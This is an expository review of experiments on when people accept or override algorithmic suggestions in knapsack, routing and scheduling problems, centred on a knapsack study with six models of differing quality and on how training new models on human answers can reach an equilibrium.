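# When people override algorithmic suggestions in packing, routing and scheduling problems

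## What an override is and how its quality is measured

A combinatorial problem involves choosing the best of a very large number of discrete combinations or orderings. Examples include loading a lorry, planning a delivery round and deciding which job a machine should do next. Firms often give such problems to a solver, a program that searches for good or optimal solutions, but let a person make the final decision. The solver shows the person a complete or partial solution, called a suggestion, and the person can carry it out unchanged or override it by doing something else.

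An override may improve or worsen an algorithm's solution. A solver can check far more combinations than a person can, but the person may have private information, meaning facts the algorithm does not use, such as a road closure or a crushed box. Packing, routing and scheduling are good settings for studying whether overrides help because each solution has a definite value in money, kilometres or minutes, so researchers can often calculate exactly what an override gained or lost.

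### The knapsack problem

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the knapsack problem. A person has a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and a knapsack that holds a limited total weight. The task is to choose the items with the highest total value that stay within the limit. In the standard "0-1" version each item goes in whole or stays out. Write xᵢ = 1 if item i goes in and xᵢ = 0 if it stays out, with wᵢ for its weight, vᵢ for its value and W for the limit. The problem is then:

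maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ W, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

Routing means finding the shortest way to visit a set of places. Bin packing means fitting a set of items into as few containers as possible. Scheduling means deciding the order in which to run a set of jobs, and which machine or worker does each one, so that the work finishes as soon as possible.

Suppose the weight limit is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 9. Items B and C weigh 5 each and are worth 7 each. An obvious rule, which computer scientists call the greedy algorithm, is to take items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. A is worth 1.5 per unit and the other two are worth 1.4, so someone following the rule takes A, has 4 units of room left, and stops at a value of 9. But B and C together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 14. A is the most valuable item, both in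 total and per unit of weight, and is a bad choice only because it leaves too little room for B or C.

Finding the better packing therefore takes search. Three items allow eight sets, counting the empty one, and a reader can check them all. But n items allow 2ⁿ sets, so the number doubles with each further item (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018, *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*). Ten items allow 1,024 sets, and the eighteen items in one experiment on algorithmic recommendations allow 262,144. By contrast, comparing two given sets takes only addition. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) describes this difference in terms of complexity theory. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows only as a polynomial of its size, but checking whether a particular set reaches a certain value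 is fast.

Being sure that a set is the best is harder than adding or comparing. Someone who accepts a suggestion because it looks unbeatable is judging that no other set that fits has a higher value. Confirming this requires ruling out all the others, whereas finding one better set is enough to disprove it.

The three items also show how a person can check a bad suggestion and miss the better option. Suppose the software suggests A alone. No other item fits beside it, and swapping it for B or C lowers the value from 9 to 7. A person who tries only one-for-one swaps will wrongly conclude that the suggestion is as good as it can be, because reaching 14 requires replacing A with both B and C.

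People can compare solutions easily only when someone shows them the totals. *Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people struggled to pick the optimal solution out of several. In the paper's own experiment, 73 participants saw pairs of optimal packings that a solver had found and chose the one that was easier to understand. They favoured packings that stayed close to a greedy rule, had simple contents in each bin and appeared in sorted order. This suggests that people may go by these features when they can't tell which solution is optimal, so an optimal packing that departs from the greedy rule may look odd to them. The experiment asked about understanding, not acceptance, so it remains a conjecture that people override odd-looking optimal packings more often.

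### Why a person cannot split the difference

Most research on how people use algorithmic advice concerns numbers: a forecast of sales, a guess at a weight. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use the standard measure, weight on advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and revises. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

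Someone who first estimates 150 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 156.5 has moved halfway to the advice, which is a weight on advice of 50%. According to earlier research that Logg and colleagues summarise, people should give about that weight to advice from one randomly chosen person, but they typically give it only 30–35%.

A person who cannot tell which of two numerical estimates is better loses little by averaging them. If the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel. For example, if the truth is 164 and two people say 150 and 170, their errors are 14 and 6, but the average of 160 is off by only 4. If both estimates fall on the same side, nothing cancels, but the error of the average is still no larger than the average of the two errors.

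Combining two packings can produce one that is worse than either. Suppose a person proposes packing item A in a knapsack and the software proposes items B and C. Items can't be split. Taking A from one proposal and B from the other gives a weight of 11, which exceeds the limit. Dropping A leaves only B, worth 7, which is less than either proposal is worth. Combining two good routes can also fail, because the first half of one and the second half of the other may visit some addresses twice and miss others. A packer who half trusts the software can follow it in half of the cases, or keep part of its solution and rebuild the rest so that the parts fit.

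Averaging in a constant proportion can increase error when the person sometimes has information the algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information about the product, a pattern the paper calls naïve advice weighting. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and strayed too far from it when they did not. This raised prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. In a third, an intervention that steered participants to deviate only because of their private information cut it by 34%.

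The lesson about private information should carry over to packing and routing, where a person also does best by departing from the algorithm selectively. The mechanism does not carry over, because a forecaster with a bad habit of mixing still ends up between two sensible numbers, but combining two sensible packings may not produce a sensible one.

### How well people do without help

An override replaces at least part of the algorithm's work with the person's, so the natural baseline is how well people do without a suggestion. Murawski and Bossaerts gave twenty volunteers eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total weight and value as participants added and removed items, and pay rose with the value of the solution. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, according to the later review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*.

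Participants found the optimum in 37.4% of attempts, ranging from under 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. Their average solution was still worth 97.4% of the optimal value, while a program that filled the knapsack at random would have averaged 85.3%. Murawski and Bossaerts call the ratio of attained to optimal value economic performance. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024), a knapsack experiment with algorithmic recommendations, also defines a measure of that name. In the three-item example, packing only item A gives an economic performance of 9/14, or 64%.

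Across the eight problems, average economic performance was higher where fewer people found the optimum (a correlation of 0.84, though from only eight data points). Missing the best solution may reduce performance very little, and reporting only how often people find the optimum can make small losses look large.

Click records show that participants tended to start by adding the items with the highest value per weight, as the greedy rule prescribes. They then tried to improve on the result, but they rarely removed an item they had put in early, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced their final one. They tried about 14 different sets on average, out of some 1,400 ways of filling the knapsack. To predict which problems participants would fail to solve, Murawski and Bossaerts used a measure named Sahni-k, the smallest number of items that someone must place correctly before the greedy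 rule can complete the best solution. The three-item problem has a Sahni-k of 1, because once B is in, A no longer fits and the rule adds C. Success fell as Sahni-k rose, and on problems with a high Sahni-k participants did better if they exchanged several items at once, as in replacing A with B and C.

Murawski and Bossaerts also argue that people who found the optimum mostly did not know it, since 31.2% of those who solved a problem on the first attempt failed on the second. This figure does not fully support the claim, because more than two thirds did solve it again, and a participant might recognise the best set and still forget which items were in it. But some uncertainty of this kind is to be expected, given the structure of the problem. A person considering an override may therefore not be sure whether their own solution is better or worse than the suggestion unless the totals are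 on the screen.

Twenty people is a small sample, but the link between Sahni-k and success also appeared in an earlier experiment with 124 participants on the same problems and in *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023). In the 2023 trial, 40 participants solved knapsack problems in four sessions, one after taking a placebo and the other three after taking different stimulant drugs. They found the optimum in 50.3% of attempts, and less often as Sahni-k rose from 0 to 4. The drugs slightly lowered the value that participants reached, so the trial is better evidence for Sahni-k as a measure of difficulty than for any particular baseline for performance.

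Sahni-k belongs to the knapsack problem. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for a measure that would work for other problems too, and used yes-or-no questions. In the routing task, 23 people had up to 40 seconds to say whether some path through 20 cities was no longer than a stated limit. They were right 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison the paper takes in an earlier knapsack experiment, with six items and 25 seconds, in which people were right 83% of the time when asked whether some set reached a target value. The measure, instance complexity, is the distance between the target and the best attainable result, scaled to the size of the problem. For the knapsack it is

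|target value − highest attainable value| ÷ sum of the values of all items.

Questions were hardest when this distance was close to zero. The distance accounted for 74% of the differences in average accuracy between routing problems and 47% of those between knapsack problems.

That result suggests that the better an algorithm's suggestion is, the harder it should be to tell whether it can be improved. A person deciding whether to override has to judge whether some solution beats the one on the screen. If the software suggests A, worth 9, the question is whether any set is worth at least 10, and the distance is 4/23, or 0.17. If it suggests B and C, the threshold is 15 and the distance is 1/23, or 0.04. This is an inference, because Franco and colleagues tested only target numbers, not suggestions. Data from Yadav and colleagues point the same way. They timed the pauses between moves while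 22 people worked on ten-item problems, and treated each pause as time spent deciding whether a better set existed. Pauses were longest near the boundary where the answer switches from mostly yes to mostly no. They call this initial evidence, and part of each pause must have gone into reading the numbers.

### Accepting, adjusting and rejecting

A person who accepts a suggestion submits it or carries it out unchanged. A person who adjusts it keeps some of it and changes the rest, for example by swapping an item or moving a stop on a route. A person who rejects it discards it and builds a solution from scratch. Adjusting and rejecting both count as overrides. The difference between them is one of degree and depends on what the interface permits. Some systems have the person start from the suggestion, while others show the suggestion beside an empty knapsack. People are reluctant to remove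 items that went in early, so the starting point may well affect the result.

Overriding a suggestion is a behaviour, which researchers distinguish from an opinion about the system. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help reach the goal, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the suggestion. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and stress the difference because each can occur without the other. A driver may follow a route he distrusts because the depot requires it, or rate the planner highly and still take the road he knows. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's quality, and experiments with route solvers have measured what changes it.

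In the literature that Raees and Papangelis cover, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Those definitions suit a diagnosis, which is right or wrong, but not a packing worth 97% of the optimum. For combinatorial problems, over-reliance has to mean keeping a suggestion when the person could have produced something better, and under-reliance has to mean replacing it with something worse. Over-reliance is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what the person could have produced. Researchers get this estimate by collecting the person's solution before the suggestion appears, or by collecting solutions from a group that works without help.

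Complacency is narrower than over-reliance. It means accepting a suggestion without doing the checks that would have revealed its faults. The packer who tries both one-for-one swaps for A, sees the value fall each time and then accepts the suggestion has over-relied on the software but has not been complacent. Acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two, so an experiment has to record the checking, through clicks, time or requests for information.

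Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's output even when it outperforms human judgment. The phrase comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and Logg and colleagues complain that others cite the paper for more than it found. Participants in its experiments avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Those in the control conditions, who had not seen it err, chose the algorithm more often than their own forecast or another person's.

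Logg and colleagues found the opposite leaning, which they call algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, against 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The effect shrank when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters used the advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Someone deciding whether to override an algorithm also chooses between its solution and their own, so the decision resembles the condition in which appreciation was weakest. Neither leaning is enough to judge whether a particular override was good.

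### Adding up gains and losses

For that, the plainest yardstick is the suggestion itself. Take every decision in a study, accepted suggestions included, and subtract the value of the suggestion from the value of what the person submitted. The difference is zero when the person accepts. When an override lowers the value, the amount lost is the shortfall. The average over all decisions then follows from four numbers:

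average change = (share of improving overrides × their mean gain) − (share of worsening overrides × their mean shortfall).

The shares are fractions of all decisions. If a study instead reports the fraction of overrides that were improvements, that figure has to be multiplied by the override rate to get a share of all decisions.

Suppose people face 100 suggestions, each worth 95% of the optimum. They accept 70 and override 30. Of the overrides, 10 gain 3 percentage points each, 18 lose 4 points each and 2 make no difference. The average change across all 100 suggestions is 0.10 × 3 − 0.18 × 4 = −0.42 points. Overriding lowered the average result, even though a third of the overrides were improvements. With gains and losses of these sizes, overriding raises the average only if there are more than four improving overrides for every three harmful ones.

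The identity holds by arithmetic, whatever causes the overrides, and it distinguishes cases that an average would combine. A small loss may come from many slight misjudgements or a few severe ones, which need different remedies. Dropping the second term gives a best-of-two benchmark, the result of always using the better of the person's solution and the suggestion, which here is 95.3%. A computer could achieve this by comparing the two totals before submission, provided the totals capture everything that matters.

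An override of a suggestion worth 95% of the optimum can gain at most 5 percentage points, but a careless one can lose far more. As suggestions improve, overrides can gain less, so people who keep overriding at the same rate and with the same skill will do more harm.

Measuring only how much a person improves or worsens a suggestion misses over-reliance. Accepting a poor suggestion counts as zero change, even if the suggestion was worth 64% of the optimum and the person could have found the better packing. Detecting over-reliance requires a comparison with the optimum, which researchers can usually compute for the small problems used in laboratories but often cannot for those in a warehouse or on a delivery round.

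Private information causes the other difficulty. Suppose the software suggests B and C, but the packer knows that B weighs 6, not the 5 recorded in the database. B and C together then weigh 11 and do not fit, and neither do A and C, so the best packing is A alone. If the packer overrides the suggestion and packs A, her choice loses 5 units of value by the software's figures, even though it is correct. To score her decision correctly, a researcher needs to know what happened afterwards, such as whether the box closed or how long the route took.

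## Knapsack choices with recommendations of six quality levels

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, by Tom Sühr, Samira Samadi and Chiara Farronato, describes an experiment that varied the quality of the suggestions and recorded the suggestion, the person's submission and the optimum for every problem. The researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. The remaining 1,289 each solved ten 18-item knapsack problems, with up to three minutes per problem. Almost 97% of them had never heard of the knapsack problem.

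Participants were randomly assigned to conditions. In the main part of the experiment, 893 people worked either without suggestions or with suggestions from one of six models that differed in quality. The other 396 people received no suggestions and worked for bonuses of different sizes.

### The screen, the pay and the six models

The screen listed each item with its weight and value. Clicking a grey item put it in the knapsack if it fitted, and clicking a green one took it out again. The screen also showed the weight limit, the time left, and the total weight and value of the chosen items, with the totals updated after every click. People in the six suggestion groups also saw the model's packing, and its value appeared at the top, near the value of their own, so they could compare the two by reading two numbers. When the three minutes ran out, the program submitted whatever was in the knapsack.

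Sühr and colleagues deliberately made the problems hard. They drew each item's weight at random between 1 and the weight limit, then chose a value that differed from the weight by at most a tenth of the limit. Weights and values were therefore almost perfectly correlated (0.98 on average), and few items had an obviously high value for their weight. Drawing weights this way also meant that the average item weighed about half the limit, so a full knapsack held only a handful of the 18 items.

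Everyone who averaged at least 70% of the optimal value received £2.00. Filling the knapsack at random yields about 60%, so careless clicking was not enough to earn the payment. In the main part of the experiment, each percentage point above 70 added 10p, so someone averaging 85% received £3.50. Participants got feedback on two practice problems, but they learned their scores on the ten real ones only at the end. They could always see how a suggestion compared with their own packing, but not how either compared with the optimum.

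A solver can find the exact optimum of an 18-item problem, but Sühr and colleagues used neural networks because they wanted suggestions at different quality levels and were interested in firms that train models to imitate past decisions. Each network used the items' weights and values and the weight limit to score how likely each item was to be in the best packing. The program then added items in order of score until it reached the limit. Training rewarded each network for matching the items in known solutions, not for the value of the packing. A network could therefore match most of the items and still produce a poor result, because one wrong item can use up the capacity needed for two good ones.

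The six networks averaged 71.7%, 80.0%, 84.4%, 88.4%, 89.9% and 92.0% of the optimal value, each with a standard deviation of 8 to 11 percentage points across problems. Some of the strongest network's suggestions were optimal, but even that network sometimes suggested solutions well below what a person could find, so people could gain by overriding selectively.

### What people submitted

The 117 people who worked without suggestions averaged 90.9%, lower than the 97.4% that Murawski and Bossaerts recorded on smaller problems, but random filling also did much worse on these problems. The table shows the results for the other six groups. "Better of the two" is the best-of-two benchmark.

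| Model's average | People | Submitted | Better of the two | Gained by improving overrides | Lost by worsening overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.7% | 64 | 89.4% | 89.6% | 17.9 | 0.2 |
| 80.0% | 78 | 90.9% | 91.5% | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| 84.4% | 194 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 88.4% | 179 | 92.1% | 94.0% | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 89.9% | 70 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 92.0% | 191 | 92.6% | 95.5% | 3.5 | 2.9 |

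The last two columns show the gain and loss from overriding, in percentage points averaged over all problems. The gain is the better of the suggestion and the submission, minus the suggestion, so it is above zero only where someone improved on the suggestion. The loss is the better of the two minus the submission, so it is above zero only where someone did worse than the suggestion. The paper's own estimates of the average change differ from gain minus loss by up to half a percentage point.

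The weakest model may have made people perform worse, but this is unproven. People given its suggestions scored 89.4%, against 90.9% for people with no suggestions. The paper's introduction presents this as a finding that poor models can harm performance, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.147). In a regression that controls for the time people spent on each problem, the loss is 1.3 points and statistically significant. That result is somewhat doubtful because its standard error is 0.44 points, while the plain comparison implies about 1 point. Time spent explains little of the variation in scores, so controlling for it should not cut the standard error by more than half.

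At the other end, people with the 92% model submitted packings worth 92.6%, which is 1.7 points above the group without suggestions. Even the 88% model seems to have helped a little, although it did worse alone than people did without suggestions, which can happen when a model and its user fail on different problems.

From the worst model to the best, the quality of the recommendations rose by 20 points, but the quality of people's submissions rose by only about 3. People fixed most of the damage in bad recommendations but kept only part of the benefit of good ones. With the 72% model, overriding improved the results and did almost no harm. With the 92% model, the improving overrides added 3.5 points and the worsening ones took away 2.9, so people spent more than a minute on each problem and barely changed the average.

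People could have gained from the recommendations by always submitting the better of their own packing and the model's. This would have averaged 95.5%, well above both the model alone and people alone, and required only noting which of two visible values was larger.

### More following, and more losing overrides

Sühr and colleagues break the loss down into two opposing trends. As the models improved, people followed them more often. But when people did not follow a better model, their own packing was much more likely to be worth less than the suggestion. The second trend outweighed the first, so the total loss grew from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

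The second trend would appear even if nobody's behaviour changed, so it does not by itself show growing stubbornness. A caption in the paper nevertheless describes participants as ignoring the better models. Someone who never looks at the suggestions and always produces a packing worth 90% would beat a suggestion worth 72%, but the same packing would be a losing override when the suggestion is worth 92%.

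Some of the rise in following may also be mechanical. Better models find the optimal packing more often, and people working alone find it on just under a fifth of the problems. When both find the same one, the submission matches the suggestion whether or not the person copied it. The closing questionnaire covered effort and difficulty but not trust, so the experiment measured reliance but not what people thought of the models.

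Optimal suggestions allow a fairer test of stubbornness because they cannot be improved, whichever model they come from, and nobody in this experiment had private information that could justify departing from them. With the 92% model, people submitted the optimal packing on 27.3% of problems. Using the model's suggestion whenever it was better than their own packing would have raised this to 33.2%. The 5.9-point difference consists of problems on which the suggestion was optimal but the person submitted something worse. The model found the optimum on about 22% of problems, so people passed up roughly 27% of its optimal suggestions.

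The same calculation gives about 29% for the 88% model and 24% for the 90% model. These estimates come from rounded averages, so the small differences between them are not meaningful. When the recommended packing was optimal, people submitted a worse one about a quarter of the time, even though the recommendation's value was on the screen. The estimates show no sign that this became more or less common as the models improved.

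### Why people submitted less than they were shown

Some of the loss may come from people who ran out of time rather than deciding against the suggestion, because the program submitted unfinished packings after three minutes. Sühr and colleagues do not separate these cases from the rest. People used 1.3 to 1.4 minutes per problem on average, less than half the time allowed, but a few may still have used all of it.

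Results from the group with the weakest model, the 72% model, help limit how much of the loss abandoned packings could explain. A packing abandoned halfway, worth say 50% of the optimum, would fall about 22 points below a typical suggestion from that model. The group lost only 0.2 points per problem in total, so at most about one packing in a hundred could have been abandoned this way. If time ran out equally often in the other groups, as the average times suggest, abandoned packings would account for less than half a point of the 2.9 points lost with the 92% model, and most of that loss would need another explanation.

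Copying the suggestion took some work, because people filled the knapsack one click at a time and the paper describes no button for accepting the suggestion. This was a small burden for someone starting with an empty knapsack, since the packings held only a few items. It was a bigger burden for someone who had already built a packing and then noticed that the suggestion was worth more, because they had to take items out before putting others in. People are reluctant to do this even when no suggestion is involved.

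The pay also gave people little reason to put up with the nuisance. The paper describes people as failing to follow the suggestions when it was in their best financial interest. With the 92% model, always submitting the better packing would have raised the average by 2.9 points, which at 10p a point is 29p for the whole session, or about 3p per problem. People may have noticed that the suggestion was worth more and decided the difference was too small to bother with.

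People may also prefer their own solution because it is theirs, or because relying on a machine looks bad. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) offers evidence for the second motive. Participants did a task with images and could revise an answer when an AI recommendation disagreed with it. The treatment concerned how they might appear to others, with no material reward at stake. Treated participants followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%. They knew that the recommendations were right 85% of the time. The drop in accuracy would follow if the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time, because 4.5% of cases multiplied by a 60-point difference in accuracy gives 2.7 points.

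Those participants took no longer over the revision than the others did, so a change in effort during the revision does not seem to explain the result. It is less clear how much of this applies to the knapsack experiment. The Prolific participants worked at home, and the paper does not mention anyone watching them, so if pride was the motive, it more likely concerned how they saw themselves than how others saw them. The experiment was not designed to distinguish pride from a wish to save clicks. Adding a button that copied the suggestion would help, since any loss that remained could hardly come from the effort of copying.

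There is little evidence that suggestions made people lazy. People with suggestions spent about as long on each problem as people without them, and most said they would have worked about as hard alone. But people who had worked alone expected that they would have slacked off with suggestions. People may still have been complacent on some problems, but this did not show up in the average time.

### What bonuses changed

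If small stakes explain part of the loss, larger ones might reduce it. The experiment didn't test this because it varied the bonus only among the 396 people who never saw a suggestion. They received no bonus, 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70. At the top rate, a perfect score earned £6.00 on top of the £2.00 base.

Bonuses made no measurable difference to performance, which averaged 89.7% without a bonus, 89.7% with 2p, 90.0% with 10p and 88.6% with 20p. People with higher bonuses did not work noticeably longer either. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason, because another group on the 10p rate took a quiz on how the bonus worked before starting and scored only 0.9 points higher than the 10p group without the quiz (p = 0.268).

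Sühr and colleagues concluded from this that one bonus was enough for the part of the experiment with suggestions, and they used 10p throughout. They did not test suggestions with other bonuses, which they list among the study's limits, and this gap matters more than most such caveats. Without a suggestion, a better score requires a better search among 262,144 sets, and people who are already trying hard may be unable to do better. With a suggestion, a better score sometimes requires only looking at two numbers and making a few clicks. A larger bonus might therefore make people look more carefully at suggestions even if it doesn't make them better at searching.

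Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, varied pay while people had AI advice, although the task was not a combinatorial problem. They asked 180 people in the US to identify the object in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to accept the answer or to solve the problem alone. If they chose to solve it, the next screen no longer showed the AI's answer. They had five minutes for all 30 photographs, so spending longer on one left less time for the others.

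The experiment starts from an argument that even a perfectly rational person will over-rely on advice if thinking takes effort. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem alone costs effort worth λ. The person does best to accept the advice whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β).

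Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving feels like losing 1p. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept advice that is right only 64% of the time, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort. The obvious remedy is to pay people a bonus θ for each correct answer they work out themselves. A bonus of λ ÷ P_H exactly offsets the effort, and a larger one encourages people to refuse good advice.

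Holstein and colleagues compared three pay schemes, with 60 people in each and the same maximum of £1.80. The baseline paid 6p for any correct answer. A flat scheme paid 3p for any correct answer and 3p more if the person had chosen to solve the problem alone. A targeted scheme paid 3p for any correct answer and offered a 6p bonus for solving the problem alone, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

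Both bonuses made people less likely to accept the AI's answer without trying the problem. They did so in 50.5% of cases under the baseline, 13.0% under the flat scheme and 19.9% under the targeted one. But under the flat scheme, people often chose to solve the problem and then gave the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 45.4%, compared with 17.3% under the baseline, and several participants said they did it for the bonus.

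The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Average accuracy was 64.3% under the baseline, 63.2% under the flat scheme and 65.3% under the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, with a t statistic of 5.04 for the targeted scheme. But they put that difference at 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, an effect of that size would ordinarily give a t of about 0.5. The weighting of the observations has probably made the averages look far more precise than they are. The drop in reliance is large enough to remain credible despite this problem.

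The targeted scheme did best on the photographs it was meant to help with, those that people tend to get right and the AI gets wrong, where accuracy was 57.3%, against 49.9% under the baseline. It also slowed people down, from about 25 photographs to about 24. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15 correct answers per person under the targeted scheme and 16 under the baseline, so an employer who cared about the number of correct answers in the five minutes would have been slightly worse off with the targeted scheme.

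The experiment shows that even payments of pennies can substantially change how much people rely on a machine, provided they are tied to the choice itself. It does not show that paying knapsack participants would close the gap between what they submitted and the better of the two packings, their own or the machine's. Holstein and colleagues were trying to reduce over-reliance, and their model predicts that people who dislike effort will copy the machine. The knapsack participants instead lost points by keeping their own packing when the machine's was better. A bonus for independence would presumably have made this worse.

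A bonus for submitting the better packing might help, but a computer can pick the better one for free. The program could have warned anyone about to submit the lower-valued packing, or kept the higher-valued one automatically. Nobody in the experiment had such a safeguard, and people who knew about it might put less work into their own packings, so the actual result could fall below the 95.5% in the table.

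### Training the next model on people's answers

Sühr and colleagues designed the experiment to study how people's responses to an algorithm's suggestions may affect its later suggestions. Their example is a company whose software suggests diagnoses to doctors. Establishing the true diagnosis for every patient would cost too much, so the company trains each new version on the diagnoses doctors settle on after seeing the previous version's suggestions. The new version will be better if the doctors correct the previous version's errors, and worse if they add errors. The company cannot easily tell which is happening, because it measures the software by how well its suggestions match the doctors' diagnoses.

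The paper describes this process with what it calls the collaborative characteristic function. For a model whose average performance is u, the function gives the average performance of people who use that model:

Δ(u) = u + δ(u).

The term δ(u) is how much better or worse people perform than the model. In the knapsack experiment, it was about 17.5 points for the weakest model and 0.5 for the strongest. On a plot of people's performance against the model's, the curve lies above the 45-degree line where people improve on the model and below it where they do worse.

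If the company then trains a new model that perfectly reproduces people's answers, the new model performs exactly as well as people did with the old one. People use the new model, produce new answers, and the cycle repeats. Performance stops changing at a stable point, where the function meets the 45-degree line and people, on average, neither improve the model nor make it worse.

Two propositions cover the simple cases. If people never lower a model's performance, whatever its quality, each generation is at least as good as the last and the process eventually reaches a stable point. If people never raise it, each generation is at most as good as the last and the process settles at or below where it started. Both proofs rely on the fact that performance has upper and lower limits and that differences below some minimum size do not count, so performance that moves in only one direction must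 stop changing after a finite number of steps. When people help some models and harm others, a stable point still exists as long as the function is continuous, but there may be several, and the company may end up at a bad one.

Neither proposition guarantees that a stable point is good. If everyone accepted every suggestion, δ would be zero everywhere, every model would be stable, and a company that began with a 72% model would keep it forever. Its measurements would look excellent, since the staff would agree with the software on every case. The process can improve or deteriorate only if people override suggestions.

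The knapsack results give a rough picture of one such path, starting with the 72% model. People using that model submitted packings worth 89.4%, so a model that learned to imitate those packings perfectly would be an 89.4% model. The experiment didn't test one, but linear interpolation between the 88.4% and 89.9% models, whose users submitted 92.1% and 93.1%, suggests that its users would submit about 92.8%. A second round of training would therefore produce a model stronger than any in the experiment. People added almost nothing at around that level, so Sühr and colleagues place the equilibrium near 92%.

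The path is short because people's results depended little on the model they had. They submitted packings worth between 89% and 93% whatever suggestions they saw, so a company could start with almost any model in the tested range and end up at the same quality, a little above what people achieve alone.

It is less clear whether the process stops there. Sühr and colleagues call the 92% model a stable point because people improved on it by only 0.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.46). Those two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.7 points, so people might have improved on it by more than a point or done slightly worse. People also found the exact optimum more often than each of the six models did, by 5.4 percentage points for the strongest, so the experiment has no stable point by that measure.

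Training each new model on the better of the suggested packing and the person's own would raise the whole function. It would also satisfy the condition of the first proposition, since the better packing is never worse than the suggestion, so no generation could be worse than the one before, however badly people chose. With the 92% model this rule gives 95.5%, still well above the 45-degree line, so the process would go on improving beyond the range of the experiment.

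But the rule requires someone to know what each solution is worth. This is easy in packing, but a company that can score every packing has little reason to train a model on people's choices, because a solver could search for the highest score directly. The company with the diagnoses does need to learn from people, but it has no scores to compare. For such cases, Sühr and colleagues suggest more modest measures, such as having outside experts confirm diagnoses, following up with patients, or training only on decisions that the company has good reason to believe are right.

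### How much of the path the experiment supports

Sühr and colleagues trained all six networks in the experiment on optimal solutions rather than on participants' answers, and used them as stand-ins for successive generations. Running each generation in turn would have meant collecting answers, training a network and recruiting a new group every time. They checked afterwards that networks trained on the participants' answers cover a wide range of performance that includes the six levels they had used. This shows that the quality levels were realistic, but the errors may not have been. A network trained on people's answers might make the same mistakes as people, who would then be less likely to notice them or to have a better answer. Suggestions and submissions would fail on the same problems more often, so taking the better of the two would help less.

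The assumption of perfect imitation is harder to accept. The experiment's networks were trained on optimal solutions, but even the best one produced packings worth only 92% of the optimal value, and the worst reached 72%. These figures exaggerate the difficulty of imitation, because the researchers wanted networks of varying quality, not the best one they could build.

An appendix to the paper considers imperfect learning and concludes that the process can still settle, though possibly after a decline. As an illustration, suppose every new model performs 8 points worse than the answers it learned from. In the experiment, people using the 72% model reached 89.4%, so a model trained on their answers would reach 81.4%. People using that model would reach about 90.9%, which would produce a model of about 83%. The process would stop there, with people at about 91%, the same as they achieved with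 no suggestions. The gain over unaided work in the paper's equilibrium therefore depends on how well each model imitates the answers it learns from.

The straight lines between the six tested models are a smaller worry, at least for the broad shape. Some of the points are uncertain because the groups with the 72%, 80% and 90% models had fewer than 80 people each, and the slight fall in submissions from the 90% model to the 92% model is probably noise. The paper's first proposition also requires that people do no harm at any level of quality, but the experiment tested no models below 72%.

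The experiment also did not test models above 92%, the range that matters most for packing software. Unaided people averaged 90.9%, so even the strongest model was barely better than they were. If a solver always found the optimum, overriding it could never improve the result, and people would lower the average if they still passed up a quarter of perfect suggestions, as they did here.

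## Choosing whether to reveal a free decision aid

In *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues offered people an optimal suggestion, so nobody could earn more by overriding it. The suggestion was free, but participants had to click a symbol to see it, which made it possible to distinguish people who never looked from people who looked and did something else. In the experiment by Sühr and colleagues, the suggestion was always on the screen, so nobody could tell whether a person who submitted something worse had read it.

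The two experiments, published in the journal *Decision Analysis* (2026), ran online in German. About nine in ten participants were students, and the average age was 23.

### Ten orders and one machine

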